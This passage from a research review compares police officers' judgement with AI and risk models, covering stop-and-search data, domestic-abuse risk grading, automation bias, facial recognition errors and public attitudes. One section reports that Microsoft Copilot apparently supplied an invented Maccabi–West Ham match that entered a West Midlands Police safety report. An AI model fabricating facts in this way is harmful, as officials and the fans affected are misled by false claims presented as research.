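NYCLU (2019), a civil liberties group that campaigned against the stops, also reports that between 2014 and 2017 New York officers frisked black and Latino people more often than white people, but were less likely to find a weapon when they did. Officers frisked 64 per cent of the innocent people in 73,055 stops and used force on 24 per cent. The lower success rate for black and Latino people suggests that officers needed less evidence to frisk them. It isn't proof, because average success rates can differ even if officers apply the same standard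 to everyone. For example, one group might include a few people who are almost certainly armed, which would raise its average.

Police sometimes argue that stops deter crime even when officers find nothing. In *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of traffic and pedestrian stops in Nashville and New York. They found that the stops fell disproportionately on communities of colour and did not achieve their stated safety goals.

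### How a hunch can mix skill and prejudice

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, offers one explanation of how the same mental process could produce both good hunches and prejudiced ones. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next, and when a prediction fails, the person either revises her beliefs or acts to learn more. The theory defines surprise as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the brain gave to what it then perceived. With base-2 logarithms, an event with an even chance has a surprise of 1, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a surprise of about 10.

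On this account, a hunch is a large surprise that the officer feels before she can explain it. She may then take her racing heart as further evidence that something is wrong, even though her own alarm caused it. Researchers have proposed this as a theory of police hunches but have not yet tested it on officers.

If the theory is right, an officer's hunch picks out what is unusual to that officer, which may not be dangerous. A car drifting between lanes is both unusual and dangerous. A black man walking through a rich white neighbourhood isn't dangerous, but he may surprise an officer who rarely sees black people there.

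Her expectations also depend on whom she has searched before. Suppose she has searched 2,400 people from one group and found 24 weapons, and 300 people from another and found 6. Four fifths of the armed people she remembers came from the first group, so that group may seem more dangerous to her. But she found weapons on only 1 per cent of the people she searched from that group, compared with 2 per cent from the second. Her hunch is wrong even though her memories are accurate, and more experience of the same kind would strengthen it.

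Training can improve skill without removing prejudice. In a 2014 study that Suss and Boulton describe, police officers and civilians had to decide quickly whether to shoot armed and unarmed men on a screen. The officers were faster and more accurate, and race affected their errors less, but they were still biased towards shooting unarmed black men. Training removed the bias under controlled conditions, but the bias could return when the task became more demanding, and real confrontations are among the most demanding parts of police work.

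### Predicting domestic abuse

The most direct comparison between officers and models comes from domestic abuse cases. Most British forces have used a questionnaire called DASH, in which an officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she is very frightened and whether the abuse is getting worse. The officer uses the answers and her own judgement to grade the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Victims graded high-risk receive much more help.

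*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) compared officers' grades in 41,570 cases from a large British force with what happened in the following year. All the cases involved partners or former partners. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) did the same with calls to Greater Manchester Police. It found a higher rate of harm, partly because it used a broader definition of violence and included repeat calls.

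| | Turner and colleagues | Grogger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases followed by serious harm or violence within a year | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Cases that officers graded high risk | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| Harmful cases that officers had graded high risk | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Accuracy of officers' grades | 91.4% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy of always predicting no harm | 94.4% | 88.2% |
| Officers' AUC | 0.544 | 0.515 |

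Always predicting no harm scores higher but would protect nobody. A fairer measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose we pick at random one victim who later suffered serious harm and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the officer gave the first a higher grade, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the data from Turner and colleagues, the first victim would have the higher grade about 26 per cent of the time and the same grade about 57 per cent of the time, so the officers' AUC was 0.26 + 0.57 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.55, hardly better than chance.

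Some high grades that look like mistakes may be successes, since the extra help might have prevented an attack. Turner and colleagues accept this but think it changes little, because officers had given a lower grade to 94.3 per cent of the victims who later suffered serious harm. Neither study includes harm that nobody reported to the police.

Models did better with the same questionnaire, but not by much. The best simple model in Turner and colleagues' study had an AUC of 0.596. When Grogger and colleagues' model flagged about as many calls as officers did, 11 per cent of the calls it passed as lower risk still ended in violence, compared with 11.5 per cent for the officers. When they set the model to treat a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, it missed only 634 of the test cases that ended in violence, while officers had missed 1,702. But their error rates imply that it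 flagged about half of all the calls, compared with the officers' 8.5 per cent, and no force could give intensive help to half of its callers.

The main problem seems to be the information. Turner and colleagues found that no single answer on the form predicted much. The victim's fear and a sense that the abuse was getting worse influenced officers' grades most, but the abuser's criminal record and problems with drink, drugs or mental health were slightly better predictors. In about a fifth of the cases they started with, every answer on the form was "not known". Officers in different forces also used the grades very differently. Grogger and colleagues cite a 2014 inspection in which 10 of 28 forces graded fewer than 10 per cent of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80 per cent that way.

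Grogger and colleagues made better predictions from two years of criminal records than from the questionnaire, and adding the questionnaire to the records helped only a little. *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) also found that DASH added practically nothing to its model. The model's accuracy varied between ethnic and social groups, but the model predicted better than the officers' grades for every group. Some forces have since adopted a newer questionnaire, DARA, but DASH is still the most common, according to Research in Practice, an organisation that supports people who work with children and families.

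### Who should make which judgement?

Models have the advantage when cues are weak, similar cases are common and records show how each case ended. Domestic-abuse grading and checking the grounds for weapon searches meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that a formula is consistent and can pick up patterns too faint for people to notice. But a model can beat officers and still be poor. A model with an AUC of 0.596 would rank the wrong victim as higher risk in about two pairs out of five, so officers should never stop listening to a frightened woman because of a low score.

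Machines can also do better than people when cues are very reliable, because people's attention lapses. An officer who reads number plates for eight hours will miss some that a camera catches.

Officers probably judge the silent driver better than a machine would. His situation is poorly suited to a formula, and the officer can test her hunch and see the result at once, for example by tapping on the window. But this conclusion rests on theory, interviews and comparisons between officers, not on a direct comparison with a machine.

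For several important tasks, there are no good measurements of how well either officers or AI perform. Published research doesn't establish how often call handlers' urgency grades match what patrols find, how often officers mistake illness for drunkenness, or whether experienced officers calm people better than a new recruit advised by a current language model would. Without those measurements, we can only guess whether officers have good intuition for these tasks or whether AI would do better.

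Police forces could improve officers' hunches as well as measure them. A hospital could tell the officer, with the patient's consent, whether the man she brought in was drunk or diabetic. She could also write down, before each search, her estimate of the chance that she will find something. If she writes "20 per cent" before 50 searches, she should find something in about ten. If she finds something in only one, she and her sergeant will learn that her hunches are less reliable than she thought.

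## Does a human check correct the machine?

Suppose an officer has to decide at the roadside whether a driver is drunk, and a machine that analyses his speech gives its own answer. The officer alone would be right in 70 per cent of stops and the machine in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 stops we should expect:

- 56 in which both are right (0.7 × 0.8)
- 6 in which both are wrong (0.3 × 0.2)
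- 24 in which only the machine is right (0.3 × 0.8)
- 14 in which only the officer is right (0.7 × 0.2).

The officer and the machine disagree in 38 stops, and the officer has to decide which answer to use. The machine alone would get 80 stops right, so the pair does better only if she decides more than 24 of the 38 correctly, or 63 per cent. Always accepting the machine's answer would get her exactly 24. To do better, she has to overrule it and correct more errors than she creates. If she overrules it in 10 of the 14 stops where it is wrong and in 4 of the 24 where it is right, the total rises to 86. If she overrules it in half of each group, she corrects 7 errors and creates 12, and the total falls to 75.

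| Officer alone | Machine alone | Stops in which they disagree | Share of these she must settle correctly to match the machine | Total right if she settles them all correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 50% | 91% |
| 70% | 80% | 38% | 63% | 94% |
| 60% | 80% | 44% | 73% | 92% |
| 70% | 95% | 32% | 89% | 98.5% |

Checking the machine gets harder as it improves, because a larger share of their disagreements are then the officer's mistakes. The example also assumes that she decides independently, which is difficult once she can see the machine's answer.

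### Following too much or too selectively

Automation bias means following a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An officer with this bias would accept that the driver was drunk although she could see his glucose meter. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice only when it confirms what one already believed. An officer who did this would accept a result of "drunk" because she had thought so from the start, but would have dismissed a result of "sober".

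Doctors can show strong automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they classified about 46 per cent correctly, and inexperienced radiologists about 20 per cent.

Public officials may behave differently. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people made a decision about teachers' contracts with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. In the first, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants showed selective adherence: they followed advice more readily when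 it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, showed neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had put the civil servants on their guard. If so, people can resist selective adherence, at least for a while.

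In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen invited about 400 Dutch police officers to an online experiment. They used answers from 124, who between them completed 294 short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help fence off the area by going to one of two places. A mock AI, modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of the places.

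In a 2×2 design, the researchers randomly varied whether the advice matched or contradicted what officers would normally think, and whether it came with an explanation. Interviews had shown, for example, that officers expect cash machine robbers to escape by motorway in fast cars, so advice to wait near the motorway matched their intuition.

| Average trust in the advice (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
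|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their own judgement about 0.4 points more, after the researchers allowed for each officer answering several scenarios. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice, although that estimate only just reached statistical significance. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than following it blindly.

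The second half of that conclusion has less support than it seems. Officers scored even contradictory advice above the midpoint of the scale, so they didn't clearly reject it. More importantly, an officer who already favours the motorway will go there whatever the AI recommends. To learn whether the advice changed anyone's choice, we would need to know how often officers chose each place without advice. The researchers included a group without advice, but left it out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers caught the machine's errors or just disagreed with it.

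### Do explanations help?

In theory, an explanation should let an officer see when the machine has missed something. In the robbery scenario, the explanation for the motorway site was that robbers often flee that way, and the other explanation was that the site would stop them reaching a neighbouring town. Explaining the advice did not significantly increase trust in either kind. A larger experiment might detect a small effect, but more trust would be useful only if the advice were reliable.

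*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people trust an AI appropriately, which roughly means following it when it is right and not when it is wrong. The participants were 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people without police experience. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes and chose where to send a patrol, then saw the AI's choice and made a final one. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw one in words, pictures or both.

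No type of explanation led to more appropriate trust. Retired officers who got explanations in words and pictures trusted the system more than the others did (an average of 61 against 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but their decisions were no better. With 12 officers in four groups, these results could easily be due to chance. In the more reliable comparison, among 180 lay users, people found explanations with pictures more useful than no explanation, but explanations did not change how much they trusted the system or how appropriate that trust was.

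The scores were low, with officers choosing correctly in four of the eight rounds on average and lay users in three. The study was designed so that the AI was right in four rounds and the notes pointed to the right place in five, so someone who always followed the notes would have scored five. But the researchers had assigned the correct answers in advance, and participants had no real crimes to work them out from, so the scores are weak evidence about anyone's skill at policing.

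Half of the retired officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the AI's recommendation. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that officers used it to confirm their own judgement. An explanation can sometimes make people check less. Twelve lay users wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because finding out whether it was right was too much work.

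### Evidence from other fields

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two when people chose between options, and did better when people created something, such as a text.

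The pattern fits the worked example. Adding the AI improved the results where people were better than it, but adding a person made them worse where the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it in the wrong cases. Explanations made no significant difference here either. The AI systems in these experiments are old, but people still have to recognise a newer system's mistakes, and a stronger system makes fewer obvious ones. These results are averaged over many fields, so we can't infer from them what happens in a particular control room.

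There is little such experimental evidence from law enforcement, according to Akue (2026). The College of Policing lists her master's project, *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, which was due to finish in September 2026. Participants with police or intelligence experience read about a possible terrorist whose travel, spending, contacts, purchases and online searches all have innocent explanations. One group sees only the case, and four others also see a simulated AI risk score, the model's stated accuracy and a suggested action. Akue also wants to measure whether people feel less responsible when a machine seems to have resolved the uncertainty. She writes that nobody has yet examined this.

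The question is good, but the study is small. With about 24 people in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference were around 40 percentage points, for instance if 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other recommended action. Pooling groups would help a little, but the study could still miss a smaller effect that might matter a great deal to the people whom analysts assess.

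### Scores and alerts in daily use

The largest example of officers checking a risk score is in Spain, where police have used a system called VioGén since 2007. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software grades the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. Officers can raise the grade if they think it is too low. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers left the grade unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases.

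This looks like automation bias, but the rate of agreement can't establish that. The software calculates the grade from the officer's answers, so the result already reflects some of her judgement. She may also agree because the grade is right. A better test is whether the one in 20 grades that officers change include those of the women whose risk the system underestimates. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them. The system had graded 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. Since most women receive the lower grades, some deaths among them would occur even with a fairly good system. But neither the score nor the officer's power to raise it got these 55 women the protection that a higher grade brings.

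When a live facial recognition system raises an alert, an operator takes seconds to compare two pictures before officers stop anyone. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments for a report published in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. After the accepted alerts, officers lost 4 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

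The operators did not accept every match the machine made, but they still passed more wrong matches than right ones to officers on the street. Fussey and Murray also saw officers set off after someone before the operator had finished deciding. In such cases the procedure includes a human check, but officers have already started the stop because of the alert.

The software has improved since. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among 2,077 alerts, or about one in 208. This is much better for the public, but an operator could now work for weeks without seeing a mistake, and people are bad at noticing rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a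 hundred did. An operator who has confirmed 200 correct matches in a row may assume the next alert is correct before she has compared the faces.

Risk scores can also shape decisions more gradually. *From pre-emption to slowness* (Andrejevic, Dencik and Trere, 2020) draws on two field studies of British police. One covered a unit that monitored social media for signs of disorder, and the other covered Avon and Somerset's use of Qlik Sense for tasks that included assessing offenders. In both, police insisted that professional judgement came before the technology. One officer said the software became more effective once they had accepted that it "wasn't the be-all-and-end-all".

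The organisation, however, made it harder for officers to rely on their own judgement. Qlik Sense helped decide which tasks went to which team, so officers started from a list that the software had already put in order. Managers traced gaps in the data to individual officers. Frontline staff who acted against the model had to record and explain their decision. These records are useful if someone later studies them, but they also make disagreeing with the model more work than agreeing. An officer who wrongly disagrees has her name on the explanation, while one who follows a bad score can cite it in her defence. Andrejevic and colleagues borrow a phrase for this from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compares the person in such an arrangement to a car's crumple zone because that person absorbs the blame when the system fails. They don't report how often officers departed from the model, and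 the fieldwork is now more than six years old.

### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police had far more time than a camera operator. Aston Villa were to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and the force had to advise the city's safety advisory group, which guides the council on the safety of events at sports grounds. On 16 October the group recommended that no Maccabi fans should receive tickets. After heavy public criticism, it agreed to reconsider, and its chair asked the police for a "robust" written report. The force supplied a report for a meeting on 24 October.

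The report included the invented match against West Ham United, which it placed in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. A fixture list would have shown that West Ham were in a different competition that season. Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of constabulary, found eight inaccuracies in the report, including the match, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. Several others concerned disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024.

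| Claim in the force's report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi had played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
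| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and members of parliament that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. Guildford then acknowledged this in a letter to parliament, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He retired in January 2026, and The Jewish Chronicle reports that his acting successor paused the force's use of Copilot.

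The invented match did not cause the original recommendation, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. Copilot may still have influenced the recommendation earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, refers to confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some inaccurate claims about Amsterdam were already in a letter a senior commander sent the group on 10 October, but the published documents don't show which of them Copilot produced, or when.

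Both investigations attribute the failure mainly to confirmation bias. Cooke concluded that expectations about the Maccabi fans affected what the police told the group and how strongly they put it, although he found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The Home Affairs Committee agreed, and added that the force had failed to do even basic checks on the information it received. On this account, the failure resembles selective adherence more than blind faith in a computer. Officers also exaggerated what human sources had told them, and every correction in the table would have weakened their case.

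The force had people whose job was to check intelligence, but the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, and some of the material never went through the intelligence unit. A staff member did research for the report, a senior officer compiled it, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Having several reviewers gives much less protection if each relies on the one before. If three people each have an even chance of catching an error, it gets past all of them one time in eight (0.5³) when they check independently, but half the time when the second and third assume that the first has checked.

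In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and the staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that Guildford and one of the officers failed to make sure that the report was accurate. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

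### Five months in jail after a face match

*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. A facial recognition program that searches billions of photographs from the internet had picked her out. She had never been to North Dakota before her arrest, and she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She was held in a Tennessee jail until October and then moved to one in Fargo. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after she had spent 163 days in custody.

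The software's maker had said that trained investigators must independently corroborate a match. Vagle writes that it is unclear how much corroboration took place between the search and the warrant. West Fargo's police chief admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's use of AI, and said his department had changed its policy. Vagle cites similar wrongful arrests in New York and Orlando.

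An officer's careful comparison of the two faces would not have been enough. The program selects the people who look most like the suspect, so the people it wrongly selects will also resemble the suspect. As with fingerprints, a larger collection contains more lookalikes. David White and colleagues tested this kind of review in 2015 by asking people to find a target among candidates selected by face recognition software. Passport officers who did such work every day made mistakes about half the time, no better than students. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

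A useful check draws on information the software never had, as the crime analysts did when they looked cases up in other databases. That information could come from phone records, a bank statement or a call to ask where the person was that day. In Lipps's case, any of these could have raised a doubt before police went to her door.

### Cognitive surrender and deskilling

Vagle's essay links cases like this to "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer without forming one's own. The psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who introduced the term, had people solve reasoning puzzles, some with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. People with the assistant did better than those without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong.

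Surrender differs from automation bias because the person may never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine. An officer shows automation bias if he reads Lipps's alibi and arrests her anyway, but he has surrendered if he never asks where she was. This difference matters for police training, because teaching officers to weigh conflicting evidence won't help if they don't look for any.

Officers who rely on machines for years may also lose the ability to check them. Joh's *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019) calls this deskilling and gives the older example of a metalworker who becomes a machine operator and gradually forgets how to file by hand. She expects automation to take over traffic enforcement, paperwork and prisoner transport, but also forming suspicion, which people once thought only a human could do. An officer who stops the cars a computer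 flags gets less practice at noticing what is odd about a car.

This would also have a legal effect in the United States. Courts let officers stop and search people on reasonable suspicion partly because they credit the police with trained judgement. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the case that established the rule, the Supreme Court cited a detective's 30 years of experience detecting thieves. Joh argues that courts would have less reason to defer to officers whose suspicions came from software.

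Joh's argument is a forecast, and nobody appears to have measured skill loss among police. In medicine, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found a growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. In the worked example, an officer whose accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent would have to settle 73 per cent of disagreements correctly, up from 63, just to match the machine's accuracy.

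The skills worth protecting are those that someone needs when the machine is wrong or switched off, and officers keep them by doing some of the work without it. Some other skills are not worth keeping. For example, officers who stopped trying to read guilt from fidgeting would be no worse at detecting lies.

### Remedies

A police force could have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This keeps the two judgements more independent and makes it harder for officers to accept the machine's answer without thinking. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a version of this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, using 199 participants who had to replace ingredients in meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and some still followed wrong advice.

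This method has a drawback that matters for police in particular, because an officer who has written down "drunk" may become attached to that judgement. Recording a judgement first may therefore protect against automation bias while making selective adherence worse. Participants in the experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues chose first and still used the AI badly, but no group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell whether the order helped. The officer could also write down how sure she is and what would change her mind, so that she treats a glucose meter on the seat as a reason to think again. Researchers would need to test whether that helps.

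A record of the officer's first answer, the machine's answer, her final answer and the outcome is useful even if it never changes a decision, because it lets a force count how many errors she corrected and how many she created. The force should also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where officers agreed with the machine, so that they don't face paperwork only when they disagree.

Links to sources help in a different kind of case, where a claim can be looked up. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people questions to answer with the help of a language model. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A link for the West Ham match would have led to a page about something else, or to nothing. But somebody has to open the link, and a person who already believes the claim has the least reason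 to. A force could require a named person to open the source of every factual claim in a report before anyone signs it. Risk scores and face matches have no source page to open, so an officer needs separate evidence to check them.

Karanasios and his colleague Iannacci recommend training officers to recognise bias and question AI outputs regularly. The civil servants who resisted stereotyped advice after the Dutch scandal give this some support, since they were presumably more alert than usual. But alertness from a scandal or a training day probably fades. For facial recognition, a force could borrow a practice from airport security, where software inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. If the force planted known false matches among the alerts, operators would see errors more often and the force could measure how many they catch. The system would have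 to remove each planted match before it reached officers on the street.

Checking takes time. In an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people were better at moving away from a wrong AI prediction when they had more seconds to decide. Time alone isn't enough, because an officer also needs evidence to look at and a reason to look. The lay users in the patrol experiment spent about two minutes on each round and still chose badly, and West Midlands Police had weeks. But an officer can't check without time, and police usually buy these systems to save it. If software saves 50 minutes on a report and a proper check against the video takes 30, the net saving is 20 minutes, and a force that plans its shifts around the full 50 leaves no time for the check.

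## Which decisions a person must make

Suppose a machine could handle the silent driver as well as a good officer, noticing his glucose meter, calming him, and using no more force than she would. People could still object that nobody would be accountable if it broke his arm, that he would have no one to argue with, or that it is degrading to take orders from a machine. Answering some of these objections requires a person to make the decision, while for others it is enough that a person reviews it afterwards.

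### Someone to answer for force

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold any person to account for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The developers of a system that learns can't foresee everything it will do, and the chief constable who bought it isn't at the roadside to control it. If the system misclassifies the driver's reach for his sugar tablets as a reach for a weapon, everyone involved may have a reasonable excuse.

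The best reply is that a law can assign responsibility in advance. It could make the force pay for any harm its machines cause, whether or not anyone was at fault, and require a named chief officer to approve each use. The driver might then be better off than he is now, because human policing has responsibility gaps too. In the United States, for example, the doctrine of qualified immunity protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

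Insurance can cover compensation, and the chief officer can take responsibility for the decision to use the machine. She could say that she knew it would injure about one driver in 10,000 and that officers would injure more. But she could not say why anyone thought it right to hurt this driver, because no person had thought about him. That hardly matters for a parking fine. When force is used, many people would say that the state should not hurt someone unless a person has judged it necessary in his case, and a better insurance scheme does not answer that moral claim.

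But putting a person in the loop can make accountability worse, because she may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed help and had switched off its built-in emergency braking.

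A police force could easily create a job like hers. Suppose one sergeant supervises 20 robots, each robot sends her a request for approval every ten minutes, and a proper decision takes a minute. She would have 20 minutes of work to do in every ten. She would approve most requests without looking, and every approval would be recorded under her name.

In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari also warn about remote control: when several people watch a screen and decide together whether to use force, each may feel less responsible for it. They add that people might make better decisions in a calmer room, and that nobody has studied this enough.

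### A chance to contest the decision

A person who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what it was based on, correct any mistakes, and reach someone who can change it. At the roadside, much of this happens in conversation. For example, a driver says he is diabetic, the officer looks at his glucose meter, and she decides not to arrest him.

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, call something close to this "negotiability", the room to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. They held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, using hypothetical cases that included law enforcement. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for subjective or morally complex ones. The workshops took place in late 2019, before people could talk to a language model. A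 current model could accept the driver's excuse, but a drunk driver who knew which excuses it accepted could use one to avoid arrest.

The main objection is that people need a human to review a decision they contest, but a machine can make the original decision. For example, a speed camera can trigger a fine, and the driver can dispute it in court. A machine's decision may even be easier to challenge than an officer's, because developers can record the machine's inputs and run the case again. An officer may forget her reasons, or later give better ones than she had at the time.

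The chance to appeal is a good argument for letting machines make decisions that someone can reverse. A successful appeal can get a fine refunded, but it can't undo a broken arm or an hour in handcuffs in front of the neighbours. Appeals also help only the people who make them. If a system sends out 200 mistaken fines and one recipient in ten appeals, 180 mistakes remain even if every appeal succeeds. A police force that relies on appeals should therefore also check a random sample of undisputed cases.

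An arrest is harder to undo than a fine but easier to undo than a broken arm, since a person can review it quickly. In England and Wales, a custody officer who is not involved in the investigation decides at the police station whether there are grounds to detain someone. This review can spare an innocent person a night in a cell, but only after they have been arrested and taken to the station.

### Treatment that people experience as fair

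Procedural justice is fair treatment as people experience it, which means being heard, respected and dealt with impartially. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) reviews research suggesting that people often accept a police decision that goes against them if they think the police made it in the right way. One explanation is that fair treatment persuades them that the officer means well. A machine can be consistent and polite, but people may not believe that it has good intentions, or any intentions at all.

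Trials of scripted police stops partly test whether the right words are enough. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had officers at randomly chosen breath-test operations follow a script that explained the stop and invited drivers to speak. Drivers who returned a questionnaire thought better of the police than drivers at ordinary operations. But when Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, satisfaction with the officers fell. A machine could follow such a script perfectly, but these results don't show that drivers would like it.

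The best objection to keeping a person for this reason is that people can feel fairly treated when they aren't. An officer can be charming to every driver she stops and still stop too many black drivers. Feelings also change as people get used to a technology, and someone whom officers have treated badly may already prefer a machine. So procedural justice is a better reason to ask the people police stop whether they want a person to decide, and to ask again later, than to require a person permanently.

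### What members of the public accept

Hobson and colleagues surveyed 642 people in Britain in November 2020. Each participant read a story about either a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search some suspicious men or an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The researchers randomly varied whether the decision came from the officer's own judgement or an algorithm, and whether it succeeded. They then combined participants' answers into scores that averaged about zero.

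| Average score | Officer's judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: stop and search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trust: hotspot | 0.19 | −0.41 |
| Fairness: stop and search | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fairness: hotspot | 0.13 | −0.12 |

People trusted the algorithm much less than a human decision-maker for the hotspot decision, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, but hardly any less for the search decision. According to the abstract, people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the study found no significant overall difference in fairness. A successful outcome raised trust more than having a human decision-maker did. Among people who read about the algorithm, those told it had succeeded were also more supportive of police use of algorithms in general.

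This is some evidence against the view that people most want a human in face-to-face encounters. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about bias in stop and search, and may therefore be more open to a machine there. But a sergeant carried out the search in every version of the story, so the experiment did not test a search by a robot. The participants also read the story at home. Two thirds were women and 5 per cent were black, so the results are little evidence of what the young black men whom police search most often would think.

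*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day discussion of 13 uses of AI among 15 police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics, with particular attention to racial bias. Small mixed groups rated each use as low risk (1), medium risk (3) or unacceptable (5). The table gives eight of the uses.

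| Use | Ratings by group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether someone will reoffend | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and statements | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
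| Classifying or summarising reports | 1, 3, 3 | 2.3 |
| Answering the public's questions | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |

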